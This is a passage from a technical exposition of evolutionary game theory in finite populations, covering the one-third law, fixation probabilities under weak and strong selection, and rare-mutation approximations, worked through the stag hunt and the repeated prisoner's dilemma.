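B's barrier is 1 − x*, so the two tests together divide such games into four groups when the population is large and selection is weak:

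| Barrier x* for A | A replacing B | B replacing A | More likely takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Selection favours it | Selection opposes it | By A |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Selection opposes it | Selection opposes it | By A |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Selection opposes it | Selection opposes it | By B |
| Above 2/3 | Selection opposes it | Selection favours it | By B |

The two fractions are special cases of one rule. Huang and colleagues give the first-order formula for any starting number of A players. In a large population it implies that a strategy with an initial share y does better than its neutral chance, which is y, if

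x* < (1 + y)/3

The limit is one third for a lone mutant, where y is close to zero, and one half for a strategy that starts with half of the population.

### Both tests on the stag hunt

Selection opposes a lone stag hunter at every population size, because the two sides of the benchmark condition are 5(N − 2) and 9(N − 1), and the first is always smaller. In a population of ten, they are 40 and 81.

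For a lone hare hunter the strategies swap roles, so a = b = 3, c = 0 and d = 5. The left side is 3 × 8 + 3 × 19 = 81 and the right side is 5 × 16 = 80, so hare narrowly passes the test. It passes because hare hunters earn 3 whomever they meet, while stag hunters meet another stag hunter in 16 of 27 encounters and average 2.96.

This narrow advantage requires a small population. In general the condition is 9(N − 1) > 10(N − 2), which holds up to N = 10, becomes an equality at N = 11 and fails for larger N. In large populations hare's barrier is 0.4, above one third. The advantage also requires very weak selection. Under the Fermi rule in a population of ten, hare's fixation probability peaks at 0.1002 and falls below 0.1 once β exceeds about 0.04.

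Hare wins the head-to-head test much more clearly, by 54 to 40 in a population of ten, and it wins at every population size. So even from N = 12 onwards, where selection opposes both takeovers, a hare takeover is the more likely of the two.

A larger reward for catching a stag would change both results. In a large population, stag becomes risk-dominant when the reward exceeds 6, but selection favours a lone stag hunter only when the reward exceeds 9. In a population of ten, these thresholds are 6.75 and 10.125.

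### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Nowak and colleagues developed the benchmark test to study how cooperation could start among defectors. In each round of their prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, while always-defect never cooperates.

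Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn a = 30 each. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too, so it earns b = 0 + 9 = 9 and its opponent earns c = 5 + 9 = 14. Two defectors earn d = 10 each. Always-defect is therefore evolutionarily stable in the classical sense, since a rare tit-for-tat player earns about 9 while the residents earn about 10. But the barrier is only

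x* = (10 − 9)/(30 − 9 − 14 + 10) = 1/17

Tit-for-tat fails the weak-selection condition in a population of three, by 75 to 76. It meets the condition in a population of four, by 123 to 110, and at every larger size. A single reciprocator can therefore have an advantage over a neutral variant without help from relatives, neighbours or other reciprocators who arrive at the same time.

However, the game must last long enough. With these payoffs, the barrier is 1/(2n − 3) for n rounds, so the average number of rounds must exceed 3 in a large population. It must exceed 6.75 in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three.

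If β stays fixed while N grows, selection eventually stops being weak in its overall effect. The exact formula with the Fermi rule and β = 0.1 gives these values for ten rounds:

| Population size N | Nρ for a lone tit-for-tat player |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 4.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 |

Tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size. In a very small population, the defector it helps is also one of its few competitors. In a population of two, for example, tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector earns 14. In a very large population, tit-for-tat must spread to many players by luck, because selection starts to help it only once it exceeds one seventeenth of the population. That is about 6 players out of 100 but 59 out of 1,000.

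At β = 0.1, Nρ peaks at about 4.5 near N = 135 and drops below 1 at about N = 915. Under weaker selection, it stays above 1 up to a larger N. A strategy passes the benchmark test if selection improves its chance of fixation, but that chance can still be low. Even at the peak, ρ is only about 3.3 per cent, so a lone reciprocator usually dies out.

### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

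Because a mutant that does worse than the residents while rare may still have a fixation probability above 1/N, Nowak and colleagues propose a separate definition of stability for finite populations. B is an ESS_N if

1. a lone A player has lower fitness than the B players, which means b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2); and
2. ρ_A is below 1/N, which under weak selection means a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

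In games with more strategies, B must meet both conditions against each of the others. For large N, the conditions become b < d and a + 2b < c + 2d.

Two games show how far this can depart from the classical definition. The payoffs below reproduce the ranges that Nowak and colleagues report:

| a, b, c, d | Classically stable | ESS_N |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 17, 1 | A and B | Only B up to N = 12, both from 13 to 52, only A from 53 |
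| 1, 28, 2, 30 | B | Only A up to N = 17, both from 18 to 21, only B from 22 |

In the game with payoffs 20, 0, 17 and 1, A is classically stable but is not an ESS_N in populations of up to 12, so classical stability is not sufficient in small populations. It is not necessary either, as the game with payoffs 1, 28, 2 and 30 shows. There, A is not classically stable, since B earns more against either opponent, yet A is an ESS_N up to N = 21. A succeeds because it earns 28 from each meeting with a B player, who earns only 2, and such meetings make up a large share of interactions in a small population.

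In large populations, classical stability is necessary for finite-population stability, apart from ties, but still not sufficient. In the game with payoffs 20, 0, 17 and 1, B is classically stable at every population size, but A's invasion barrier is a frequency of one quarter, and selection favours A replacing B once N exceeds 53.

*On selection in finite populations* (2018) notes that the selection process may affect which strategies are stable, and that almost all results on finite populations are based on the Moran or Wright–Fisher process.

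### Eight selection scenarios

Taylor and colleagues applied both parts of the ESS_N test to each strategy and found eight possible combinations of results. They used a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff, so selection need not be weak. In their terms, selection favours invasion if a lone mutant earns more than the residents, and replacement if the mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

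Three theorems rule out the other eight. If selection favours A invading B but opposes B invading A, it must also favour A replacing B and oppose the reverse. If it opposes both replacements, it must oppose both invasions. If it favours both replacements, it must favour both invasions. This leaves:

| Selection favours invasion by | Selection can favour replacement by | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A only | 1 |
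| B only | B only | 1 |
| Neither | A only, B only or neither | 3 |
| Both | A only, B only or both | 3 |

The initial payoffs are therefore enough to predict the fixation result when exactly one strategy can invade. Otherwise, an analyst has to calculate the fixation probabilities.

One published example has payoffs a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, which put the barrier at 2/9. Under the weak-selection condition, selection favours A replacing B at every population size above six. When fitness equals payoff, selection favours A replacing B only from N = 10 to N = 76. From N = 77 on, it opposes both A replacing B and B replacing A.

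In another example, a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1, and the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture with equal shares of A and B. Selection favours only replacement by B up to N = 29, replacement in both directions from N = 30 to 649, and only replacement by A from N = 650 on. Taylor and colleagues find that, for large populations in games of this type, selection favours only replacement by A if ab > cd, but such a takeover would take too long to observe in practice.

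A small effect of population size can also persist however large the population becomes. Suppose every player earns 3 from meeting an A player and 1 from meeting a B player, whatever its own strategy. Under the replicator equation, neither strategy has an advantage. But an A player cannot meet itself, so it has one fewer A player to meet than a B player does and earns 2/(N − 1) less on average. This gap shrinks as N grows, but a takeover takes proportionally more generations, so ρ_A is 1/(2N) and ρ_B is 3/(2N) for every N.

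### Where the one-third law fails

According to Wu and colleagues, the one-third law extends beyond the standard update rules to any process whose family trees follow Kingman's coalescent, a model in which lines of descent merge only two at a time. Heavily skewed reproduction breaks that assumption because three lines can merge in one very large family. A mutant then meets its own kind in less than a third of the relevant encounters, so selection favours it only if its barrier is lower than the law requires.

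The one-third law also requires selection to be weak relative to population size, with Nβ far below 1. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) shows that the criteria for success can depend on which limit is taken first. If β approaches zero first and N then grows, the one-third law holds. If N grows first at a fixed β, the fixation probability of any strategy that starts below a barrier falls far below 1/N, however low the barrier is. The Fermi rule's condition for risk dominance avoids this difficulty because it holds at every β.

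The usual form of the benchmark test requires copying to respond to small payoff differences in proportion to their size. If the Fermi function uses the cube of the payoff difference, the test depends on Σ (N − i)D_i³, and the critical barrier in a large population is about 0.377 instead of one third. If fitness in a Moran process is 1 + (βπ)³, the critical barrier also depends on the payoffs themselves. Huang and colleagues add that the conditions for the one-third law and for risk dominance both reverse if fitness or copying falls as payoff rises.

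A growing population can help mutants whose barrier is above one third. Ashcroft and colleagues simulated coordination games in populations that started with 100 individuals and grew with the square root of time, using a million runs per setting. For some barriers of one third or more, stronger selection raised the mutant's fixation probability, which does not happen in populations of fixed size. While the population is small, drift carries some mutants past the barrier. Growth then weakens drift, so these mutants are less likely to fall back below it. Very fast growth has the opposite effect, because selection becomes dominant before a mutant can spread.

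In *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, Czuppon and Traulsen (2018) let the population size fluctuate and depend on the payoffs. They find that a mutant's success depends mainly on how well it competes with residents. Their approximation for games with a barrier applies only when the barrier is near one half, so it is not a general replacement for the one-third law.

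Games in larger groups need a different condition. Let A_k and B_k be the payoffs of an A player and a B player who each have k A players among the other members of a group of m. For large populations under weak selection, Gokhale and Traulsen give these conditions:

- ρ_A > 1/N if Σ (m − k)A_k > Σ (m − k)B_k
- ρ_A > ρ_B if Σ A_k > Σ B_k

where k runs from 0 to m − 1. With m = 2 these are the conditions for pairs. In larger groups, payoffs are no longer linear in the share of A players, and the position of the barrier alone no longer decides either test.

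Suppose catching a stag takes three hunters, who each earn S if all three take part, and a hare hunter still earns 3. Stag hunters and hare hunters then earn the same when the share of stag hunters is √(3/S), which is the barrier. A lone stag hunter passes the benchmark test if S > 3 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 18, that is, if the barrier is below 0.41. Stag wins the head-to-head test if S > 9, or if the barrier is below 0.58. With S = 20 the barrier is 0.39, which is above one third, so the one-third law would wrongly imply that selection opposes the stag hunter.

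## Setting the strength of selection

The one-third law and the other simple conditions for the benchmark test assume weak selection. Whether selection is weak depends on both β and N, since a β that makes it weak in a population of ten can make it overwhelming in a population of a million.

### What β measures

β converts a difference in payoff into an advantage in reproduction or copying. Under the Fermi rule, βΔπ is the logarithm of the odds that a learner copies a model who earns Δπ more. A stag hunter who looks at a hare hunter earning 3 more switches with probability 0.51 at β = 0.01, 0.82 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 2.

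The value of β depends on the units of payoff. If hunters count their payoffs in cents instead of euros, every difference becomes 100 times larger, and β must be 100 times smaller to describe the same behaviour. The strength of selection may therefore differ greatly between two studies that use the same β.

In the replicator equation, multiplying all payoffs by β gives

dx/dt = βx(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)

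In an infinite population, doubling β makes the population evolve twice as fast along the same path to the same endpoint. Wu and colleagues point out that this does not hold in a finite population, because drift does not speed up along with selection.

### Population size times selection intensity

For a variant with a constant disadvantage s, the product Ns determines whether drift or selection dominates. In a game with payoff differences of around 1, Nβ plays the same role.

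The fixation formula shows this directly. Wang and Durrett (2018) let N grow while holding Nβ constant. Under the Fermi rule their result is

Nρ_A ≈ 1 / ∫₀^1 exp(−Nβ G(y)) dy

where G(y) is the payoff difference π_A − π_B added up over all shares of A from 0 to y. The right side contains N and β only as a product. With β = 0.01, a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over is 93 per cent of the neutral value in a population of ten, but only about 0.03 per cent of it in a population of 1,000.

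Chalub and Souza classify large-population models by letting the strength of selection, β, shrink as N^(−α), where N is the population size. If α is above 1, Nβ goes to zero and the population is nearly neutral. If α equals 1, selection and drift stay in balance. If α is between 0 and 1, Nβ grows without bound even though β vanishes, and the replicator equation is the formal limit of the Moran process.

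### Two limits in two orders

The one-third law holds only if β goes to zero before N grows, and the order of these two limits also affects ρ. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* illustrates this with a variant of fitness 1 + s among residents of fitness 1. If s goes to zero before N grows, ρ ≈ 1/N + s/2. If N grows first, ρ ≈ s for a beneficial variant and zero for a harmful one.

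The two approximations suit populations of different sizes. For s = 0.001 and N = 100, the exact fixation probability is 0.0105, which agrees with 1/N + s/2. For the same s and N = 10,000, the exact value is 0.0010, which agrees with s, while 1/N + s/2 gives 0.0006.

With constant fitness, the order affects the size of ρ but not whether it exceeds 1/N. In games, it can affect both. The table gives the conditions for large populations, leaving out ties. The last column also draws on Antal and Scheuring.

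| Game | ρ_A > 1/N if β goes to zero first | ρ_A > 1/N if N grows first | ρ_A at a small fixed β as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dominates B | Always | Always | Approaches a positive constant |
| B dominates A | Never | Never | Falls exponentially |
| Two stable states, barrier x* | x* < 1/3 | Never | Falls exponentially, with an extra factor of 1/√N |
| Coexistence, mixture at x* | x* > 1/3 | x* ≥ 1/2 | Positive constant if x* ≥ 1/2, otherwise falls exponentially |

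If strategies A and B coexist at a mixture with 40 per cent A, selection favours A replacing B when Nβ is small and opposes it when Nβ is large. For a mixture with exactly half A, *The limits of weak selection and large population size* corrects an earlier formula of Antal and Scheuring. Under weak selection, the constant is half as large in this case as it is when the mixture has just over half A.

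The head-to-head test gives the same answer in either order.

### The reversal in the stag hunt

The stag hunt among ten players shows how little selection it can take to reverse a benchmark result. These are the values for a lone mutant under the Fermi rule, where the neutral benchmark is 0.1:

| β | Nβ | Hare, weak-selection formula | Hare, exact | Stag, exact | Hare's chance divided by stag's |
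|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1002 | 0.1001 | 0.0934 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.108 | 0.057 | 0.0017 | 33 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.117 | 0.021 | 0.00002 | 1,097 |

Above β ≈ 0.04, hare's true chance is below the benchmark and falling, while the weak-selection formula keeps rising.

To see why, let S_k be hare's payoff advantage added up over the states with one to k hare hunters, with S_0 = 0. The exact formula then becomes

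Nρ = 1 / (average of exp(−βS_k) over k = 0, 1, …, N − 1)

When β is tiny, exp(−βS_k) is almost 1 − βS_k, so only the average of the S_k matters. For hare, this average is 0.17. But S_k is negative for k from 1 to 6, reaching −2.67 at k = 3, because hare hunters earn less than stag hunters until there are four of them. As β rises, the exponentials for these negative values grow quickly and outweigh the effect of the positive values at larger k.

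An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so Nρ cannot exceed exp(βS̄), where S̄ is the average of the S_k. If S̄ is zero or negative, then ρ is at most 1/N at every β. So under the Fermi rule, a strategy that fails the benchmark test under weak selection also fails it under strong selection, but a strategy that passes under weak selection, like hare, may fail when selection is stronger.

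Hare's chance here is exp(7β) times stag's, so hare has the higher chance at every positive β, and the ratio grows with β even as both chances shrink.

### Strong selection

Under the Fermi rule, as β grows, ρ for a mutant that must cross a barrier falls roughly as exp(−βL), where L is the sum of the payoff deficits on the way to the barrier. In the population of ten, L is 2.67 for hare and 9.67 for stag. Both fixation probabilities therefore approach zero and both strategies become stable, as Maynard Smith and Price's definition would suggest. Gokhale and Traulsen state more generally that under strong selection, the stability criterion for finite populations becomes equivalent to the classical one. They add that ρ has at most one maximum or minimum at intermediate selection intensities. For hare, the maximum is at β ≈ 0.02.

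Under linear fitness, selection is strongest at w = 1, where fitness equals payoff. This is the case that Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006) study together with rare mutation, and that Antal and Scheuring study without mutation. Reproduction then depends on ratios of payoffs instead of differences, and this can change even the head-to-head result. In a large population, *The limits of weak selection and large population size* finds that ρ_A exceeds ρ_B if

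∫₀^1 ln[b + x(a − b)] dx > ∫₀^1 ln[d + x(c − d)] dx

which compares the average logarithms of the two payoffs. Risk dominance compares the average payoffs themselves.

Applying this to the stag hunt requires adding 1 to every payoff so that a lone stag hunter can reproduce. With fitness equal to payoff, stag wins the head-to-head test in a large population if catching a stag is worth more than about 7.1 before the 1 is added, compared with 6 under the Fermi rule. At a reward of 6.5, stag is risk-dominant, yet in a population of 100 a lone hare hunter is about 1,200 times as likely to take over as a lone stag hunter. This is because a lone stag hunter has a fitness of 1 against 4 for everyone else, and logarithms weight such low values more heavily than a simple average does.

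### How often the ranking of strategies changes

With several strategies and rare mutations, the population spends most of its time in uniform states, and one can rank the strategies by their share of that time. Wu and colleagues (2013) asked whether the ranking under weak selection survives as β rises. For two strategies in a game between pairs, it does under any imitation rule in which higher payoffs make copying more likely. With more strategies, they drew payoffs at random and counted the games in which at least two strategies changed places:

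| Number of strategies | Random games with a change in ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 25% |
| 4 | More than 50% |
| 8 | Almost 100% |

These figures overstate the risk for many applications. Wu and colleagues searched from β = 0 up to the largest value their computer could handle, and they counted any swap, even one between the two least common strategies. Payoffs in real games also have more structure than independent random numbers. But in some well-known games, the most common strategy does change with the strength of selection. In one public goods game among groups of five, players could cooperate, defect, or cooperate and pay to punish defectors. In a population of 100, punishers were most common under weak selection and defectors under moderate selection, whether fitness was linear or exponential.

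Testing both extremes is not enough either. Wu and colleagues prove that for any β above zero, there are three-strategy games in which all strategies are equally common at both extremes but the ranking changes at that β, provided the population is large enough.

A version of rock-paper-scissors from Wang and Durrett shows how a change comes about:

| | against rock | against scissors | against paper |
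|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Scissors earns | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Paper earns | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The quantity a + b − c − d decides which of two strategies is risk dominant. Under weak selection, each strategy's rank depends on the sum of this quantity over its rivals. The sums are −2 for rock, −1 for scissors and 3 for paper, so paper is the most common.

When Nβ is large but β is still small, takeovers almost always go from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors to rock. Their rates are proportional to a lone mutant's payoff against the residents, which is 4, 2 and 1 respectively. The time spent in each state is inversely proportional to the rate of leaving it, so the population spends one seventh of its time in rock, two sevenths in paper and four sevenths in scissors. Paper's large payoff against rock shortens the time spent in rock but does not lengthen each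 stay in paper. The share of time spent in scissors overtakes paper's when Nβ is about 2, or β is about 0.002 in a population of 1,000.

The number of players per game also matters. Wu and colleagues describe a three-player game with two strategies in which the ranking stays the same under the Fermi rule but reverses under a copying function with a very similar shape.

### The case for assuming weak selection

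One argument for weak selection is that survival and reproduction usually depend on many traits and interactions, so even a large difference in one game's payoffs may hardly affect total fitness. People who imitate others also misjudge how well those others are doing, which lowers β.

The other argument is that the approximation makes the mathematics manageable. Without it, the ranking of n strategies depends in a complicated way on n(n − 1) fixation probabilities. Under weak selection in a large population with rare mutation, *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives a condition that can be checked by hand: selection favours a strategy if the average of a + b − c − d over its rivals is positive. Such formulas show which features of a game matter, whereas a simulation gives a result for one set of numbers at a time.

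Whether the approximation is justified depends on the effective population size as well as on how small the effects are. A trait that changes fitness by 0.1 per cent is nearly neutral in an effective population of 100, but in one of a million, selection determines almost everything except whether a new variant survives its first few generations.

Selection on a trait can also become strong when conditions change. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* cites the peppered moth in England, whose dark form spread after soot covered the trees that had camouflaged pale moths.

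Weak selection therefore gives good quantitative predictions when Nβ times the typical payoff difference is well below 1. Outside that range, some qualitative results still hold, such as the head-to-head result for two strategies under the Fermi rule. For three or more strategies, calculating the ranking across the plausible range of β is safer.

### Estimating β from data

An analyst who can observe individual copying decisions can estimate β using the Fermi rule. Under this rule, the probability of copying someone who earns Δπ more, divided by the probability of copying someone who earns Δπ less, is exp(βΔπ). If learners copy in 60 per cent of encounters with someone who earns 2 more and 22 per cent of encounters with someone who earns 2 less, then β = ln(60/22)/2, or about 0.5. The ratio stays the same if learners ignore a fixed share of all encounters.

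When only the resulting behaviour can be observed, one can look for values of β that reproduce it. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, did this for a game in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. In experiments, however, average offers are typically 30 to 50 per cent of the sum, and the minimum that responders demand averages 20 to 35 per cent.

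Each simulated player had an offer p and a minimum demand q. A population of 100 evolved by a Moran process with exponential fitness, and mutants drew p and q at random between 0 and 1. At selection intensities of about 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, the most common strategy had p > q > 0, as in the experiments. At an intensity of 100, the most common strategy had the smallest positive offer and demand the simulation allowed.

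Comparing two strategies explains much of this. Let fair players offer and demand a share s, while selfish players offer and demand nothing. When two players of the same type meet, each earns a total of 1 over both roles. When the types meet, the fair player earns 1 − s and the selfish player s. The invasion barrier for fairness is therefore s, so fairness is risk-dominant whenever s is below one half and also satisfies the one-third law if s is below one third.

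Strong selection works against fairness because a population can return to selfishness without crossing a barrier. When everyone offers s, a player who stops demanding anything earns the same payoff as before, so demands can fall by drift. Once they have fallen, players who offer less earn more. Returning to fairness requires crossing the barrier at s, which becomes exponentially unlikely as Nβ grows.

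Many combinations of selection intensity and mutation rate reproduced the experimental averages, so the fit does not identify β. Higher mutation rates required stronger selection to give the same result, and larger populations required weaker selection. Part of the fit also comes from the choice of mutants, whose offers and demands average one half, so that drift alone pulls both population averages towards one half. Rand and colleagues reply that drift would not make a fair strategy the most common one. However, their simulated offers vary more than real ones, and some exceed one half, whereas almost no one offers more than half in most experiments.

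They also ran an experiment with people. Participants who were less certain about how well others were doing made higher offers and higher demands, as the model predicts if uncertainty weakens selection. Those who had seen more inconsistent behaviour made higher offers but not higher demands. These associations give the direction of the effect but don't measure β. Separating β from the mutation rate would require data on individual decisions to copy or experiment.

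## Adding mutation

Fixation is permanent only if lost strategies never return. They can return through mutation, since a hare hunter may try hunting stag by mistake or out of curiosity, and offspring sometimes differ from their parents. With mutation in both directions, each strategy repeatedly takes over the population and loses it again, so neither wins permanently. In the long run, the fraction of time the population spends in each state converges to the value given by the stationary distribution.

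Mutation–selection balance occurs when mutation adds a type as fast as selection removes it. Suppose that at each update an individual switches to the other strategy with probability μ and otherwise follows the Fermi rule with β = 0.5. In a very large population of hare hunters, selection reduces the share of stag hunters at a rate of 0.635 per N steps while mutation adds μ. The share therefore settles near μ/0.635, or 1.6 per cent when μ = 0.01. In a population of ten, the number of stag hunters keeps fluctuating and occasionally reaches ten, so the balance is a probability distribution over states.

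### The rare-mutation recipe

If each new variant is fixed or lost before the next appears, the population is almost always uniform. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that in this limit an analyst only has to follow the jumps between uniform states:

1. List the uniform states, one for each of the K strategies.
2. For every ordered pair, calculate ρ_ij, the probability that a single j player takes over a population of i players.
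3. Build a K × K matrix Λ. The chance of a jump from i to j is Λ_ij = μ_ij ρ_ij, where μ_ij is the rate at which i players mutate to j. Each diagonal entry is 1 minus the rest of its row.
4. Find the shares of time π that satisfy πΛ = π and add up to 1.

With three strategies and 100 players, this approximation reduces the number of states from 5,151 to three. It ignores mixtures of three strategies because they require a second mutation before the first mutant's descendants have died out or taken over. If μ is small, the population spends a share of time proportional to μ in mixtures of two strategies, and a much smaller share in mixtures of three.

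The proof requires that a strategy nobody plays stays absent until a mutation brings it back, that two simultaneous mutations are far rarer than one, and that step 4 has a single solution. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof, which also covers some processes in which not every state can be reached from every other.

For two strategies with equal mutation rates, the recipe gives

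share of time at A = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

In the stag hunt among ten players with β = 0.5, about one in 582 stag mutants takes over a uniform population of hare hunters, while one in 17.6 hare mutants takes over a uniform population of stag hunters. The population therefore spends 582/(582 + 17.6), or 97 per cent, of its time hunting hare.

The overall mutation rate cancels here, but the ratio of the two rates still affects how the population divides its time. If hare hunters mutated 33 times as often as stag hunters, the population would spend about equal time in the all-hare and all-stag states. In economic models where the mistake rate goes to zero, by contrast, leaving a uniform state takes several mistakes at once, and a fixed ratio between the rates has no effect in the limit.

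Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each the best reply to itself. With equal mutation rates, a population of ten spends 72 per cent of its time at strategy 1, 6 per cent at strategy 2 and 22 per cent at strategy 3. If players of strategy 2 mutate a hundredth as often, the share of time spent at strategy 2 rises to 87 per cent. In a population of 50, the same change raises it only from almost zero to 0.4 per cent, because selection makes jumps into strategy 2 too rare.

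When selection is very strong, the calculation can be done by hand. Traulsen and Hauert apply it to a public goods game in which cooperators pay into a common pot, defectors only take from it, and loners stay out for a small fixed income. A single defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single loner always takes over a population of defectors. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with and earns the same as they do, so it has an even chance of being copied before it disappears. Once there are two cooperators, they earn more than the loners and take over. The population is therefore half as likely to leave the loner state as to leave either of the other two, so it spends half its time with all loners, a quarter with all cooperators and a quarter with all defectors.

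Adding punishers, who contribute and also fine defectors, changes the result. Only cooperators can replace punishers, and they do so by neutral drift, with probability 1/N. The punishers' share of time is (N + 2)/(N + 8), or 94 per cent for N = 92. The population spends only 2 per cent of its time as loners, but without that option it eventually becomes stuck in defection.

### The cycle through tit-for-tat

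The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a similar cycle. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat in finite populations with mutation. The payoffs below come from the ten-round game used earlier, with 0.1 subtracted from tit-for-tat's total to account for its complexity, since a tit-for-tat player has to watch what its opponent does.

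| | against tit-for-tat | against always-cooperate | against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 29.9 | 29.9 | 8.9 |
| Always-cooperate earns | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always-defect earns | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. Tit-for-tat does not qualify because of its cost, which makes tit-for-tat players earn 0.1 less than an unconditional cooperator among them.

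For N = 100 and β = 0.1, the Fermi rule gives these fixation probabilities:

| Residents | Tit-for-tat mutant | Always-cooperate mutant | Always-defect mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | – | 0.016 | almost 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 0.006 | – | 0.87 |
| Always-defect | 0.040 | almost 0 | – |

The likely jumps form a cycle. Tit-for-tat replaces always-defect because the invasion barrier is low enough for drift to carry it across. Always-cooperate then replaces tit-for-tat by nearly neutral drift, and always-defect quickly replaces always-cooperate.

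The population stays longest with the strategy that mutants are least likely to replace. If all mutations are equally common, always-cooperate lasts about 2 mutations on average, always-defect 50 and tit-for-tat 127. Defectors can hardly ever replace tit-for-tat directly, and unconditional cooperators have too small an advantage to replace it quickly. The population therefore plays tit-for-tat most of the time, even though tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium. Imhof and colleagues show that the time average can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat.

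This outcome depends on population size. With the same payoffs and β = 0.1, the shares of time are:

| N | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| 100 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 96% | 0.05% |

In a population of 1,000, a lone tit-for-tat player's strategy must spread by chance to about 66 players before selection favours it. That takes so long that the strict equilibrium prevails. In a population of 100, raising the cost of playing tit-for-tat from 0.1 to 0.5 halves the strategy's share, to 35 per cent.

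Mistakes during play can have the same effect as a complexity cost. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a tit-for-tat mutant in a population of 100 takes over from defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the neutral benchmark. Unconditional cooperators then invade because one accidental defection can set off long retaliation between two tit-for-tat players.

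Cycles can also occur without drift. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) added mutation to the replicator equation for the same three strategies and found regular oscillations for certain combinations of mutation rate and complexity cost. In the finite population, by contrast, the jumps occur at random times, so the time between them varies.

The shares also assume that every mutation is equally likely. If defectors turned into tit-for-tat players only a tenth as often, tit-for-tat's share in a population of 100 would fall from 71 to 20 per cent. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) re-examined the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with punishment using other plausible patterns of mutation, and found that cooperation became less common in both. Equal rates are especially doubtful where new variants are designed, as in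 AI development, instead of arising at random.

The list of strategies raises similar doubts, because leaving a strategy out gives it a mutation rate of zero. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes that the list should be unbiased and contain strategies of comparable computational complexity.

### How rare is rare?

In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) measure the recipe's error as half the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between its shares of time and the exact ones. They prove that for every two-strategy game except coexistence games, this error stays below ε if μ is below ε/(N ln N), up to a constant factor. The quantity 1/(N ln N) is 0.043 for N = 10 and 0.00014 for N = 1,000.

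These two numbers set the scale but are not themselves safe mutation rates, because the tolerated error multiplies them. The exact stationary distribution of the stag hunt with ten players and β = 0.5 shows the difference:

| μ | All hare | All stag | Mixed | Average share hunting stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 0.001 | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 81.2% | 3.5% | 15.3% | 6.3% |
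| 0.1 | 16.5% | 2.4% | 81.0% | 30.0% |

At μ = 0.01, less than a quarter of 0.043, the error is already 16 per cent. At μ = 0.1, the recipe underestimates stag hunting by a factor of ten.

For neutral strategies, Wu and colleagues' formulas also give an error of about 2N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))μ when μ is small. To keep the error below 1 per cent, the mutation rate must be below 0.00018 for N = 10 and below 0.0000007 for N = 1,000.

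A mutation rate low enough for the recipe to work in one population may therefore be far too high in a larger one. At μ = 0.001, a population of ten hunters is uniform more than 98 per cent of the time. A population of 1,000 hare hunters also produces a mutant once every 1,000 steps, but each step is a much smaller part of a generation, and the population is free of stag hunters only about a quarter of the time. The recipe still predicts the average composition almost correctly, since stag hunters make up only about 0.16 per cent of the population, but it overstates how often the population is uniform.

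For coexistence games, Wu and colleagues find that μ must be below the order of exp(−N)/√N. They assume that selection intensity and payoffs are fixed and of order 1. Weaker selection makes the exponent smaller in magnitude, and if Nβ is of order 1, the milder threshold applies to every game.

At realistic mutation rates, the recipe gives the wrong answer for the earlier example, in which each strategy earns 2 against the other and nothing against itself. With a population of 100 and β = 0.5, an observer would almost always see both strategies in roughly equal numbers, whereas under the recipe the population would spend half its time all A and half all B. Each mixture lasts for trillions of steps, so mutations would have to be rarer than about one in four trillion steps for the population to be uniform even half of the time.

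With three or more strategies, a second mutant can arrive during a slow takeover. For example, a population of tit-for-tat players resists defectors, but not once more than about 44 per cent of it cooperates unconditionally. A nearly neutral takeover takes about 2N² steps under the Fermi rule, so μ must be well below 1/N² for such interruptions to be rare. Traulsen and Hauert use this stricter rule of thumb, which for N = 1,000 means a μ well below one in a million.

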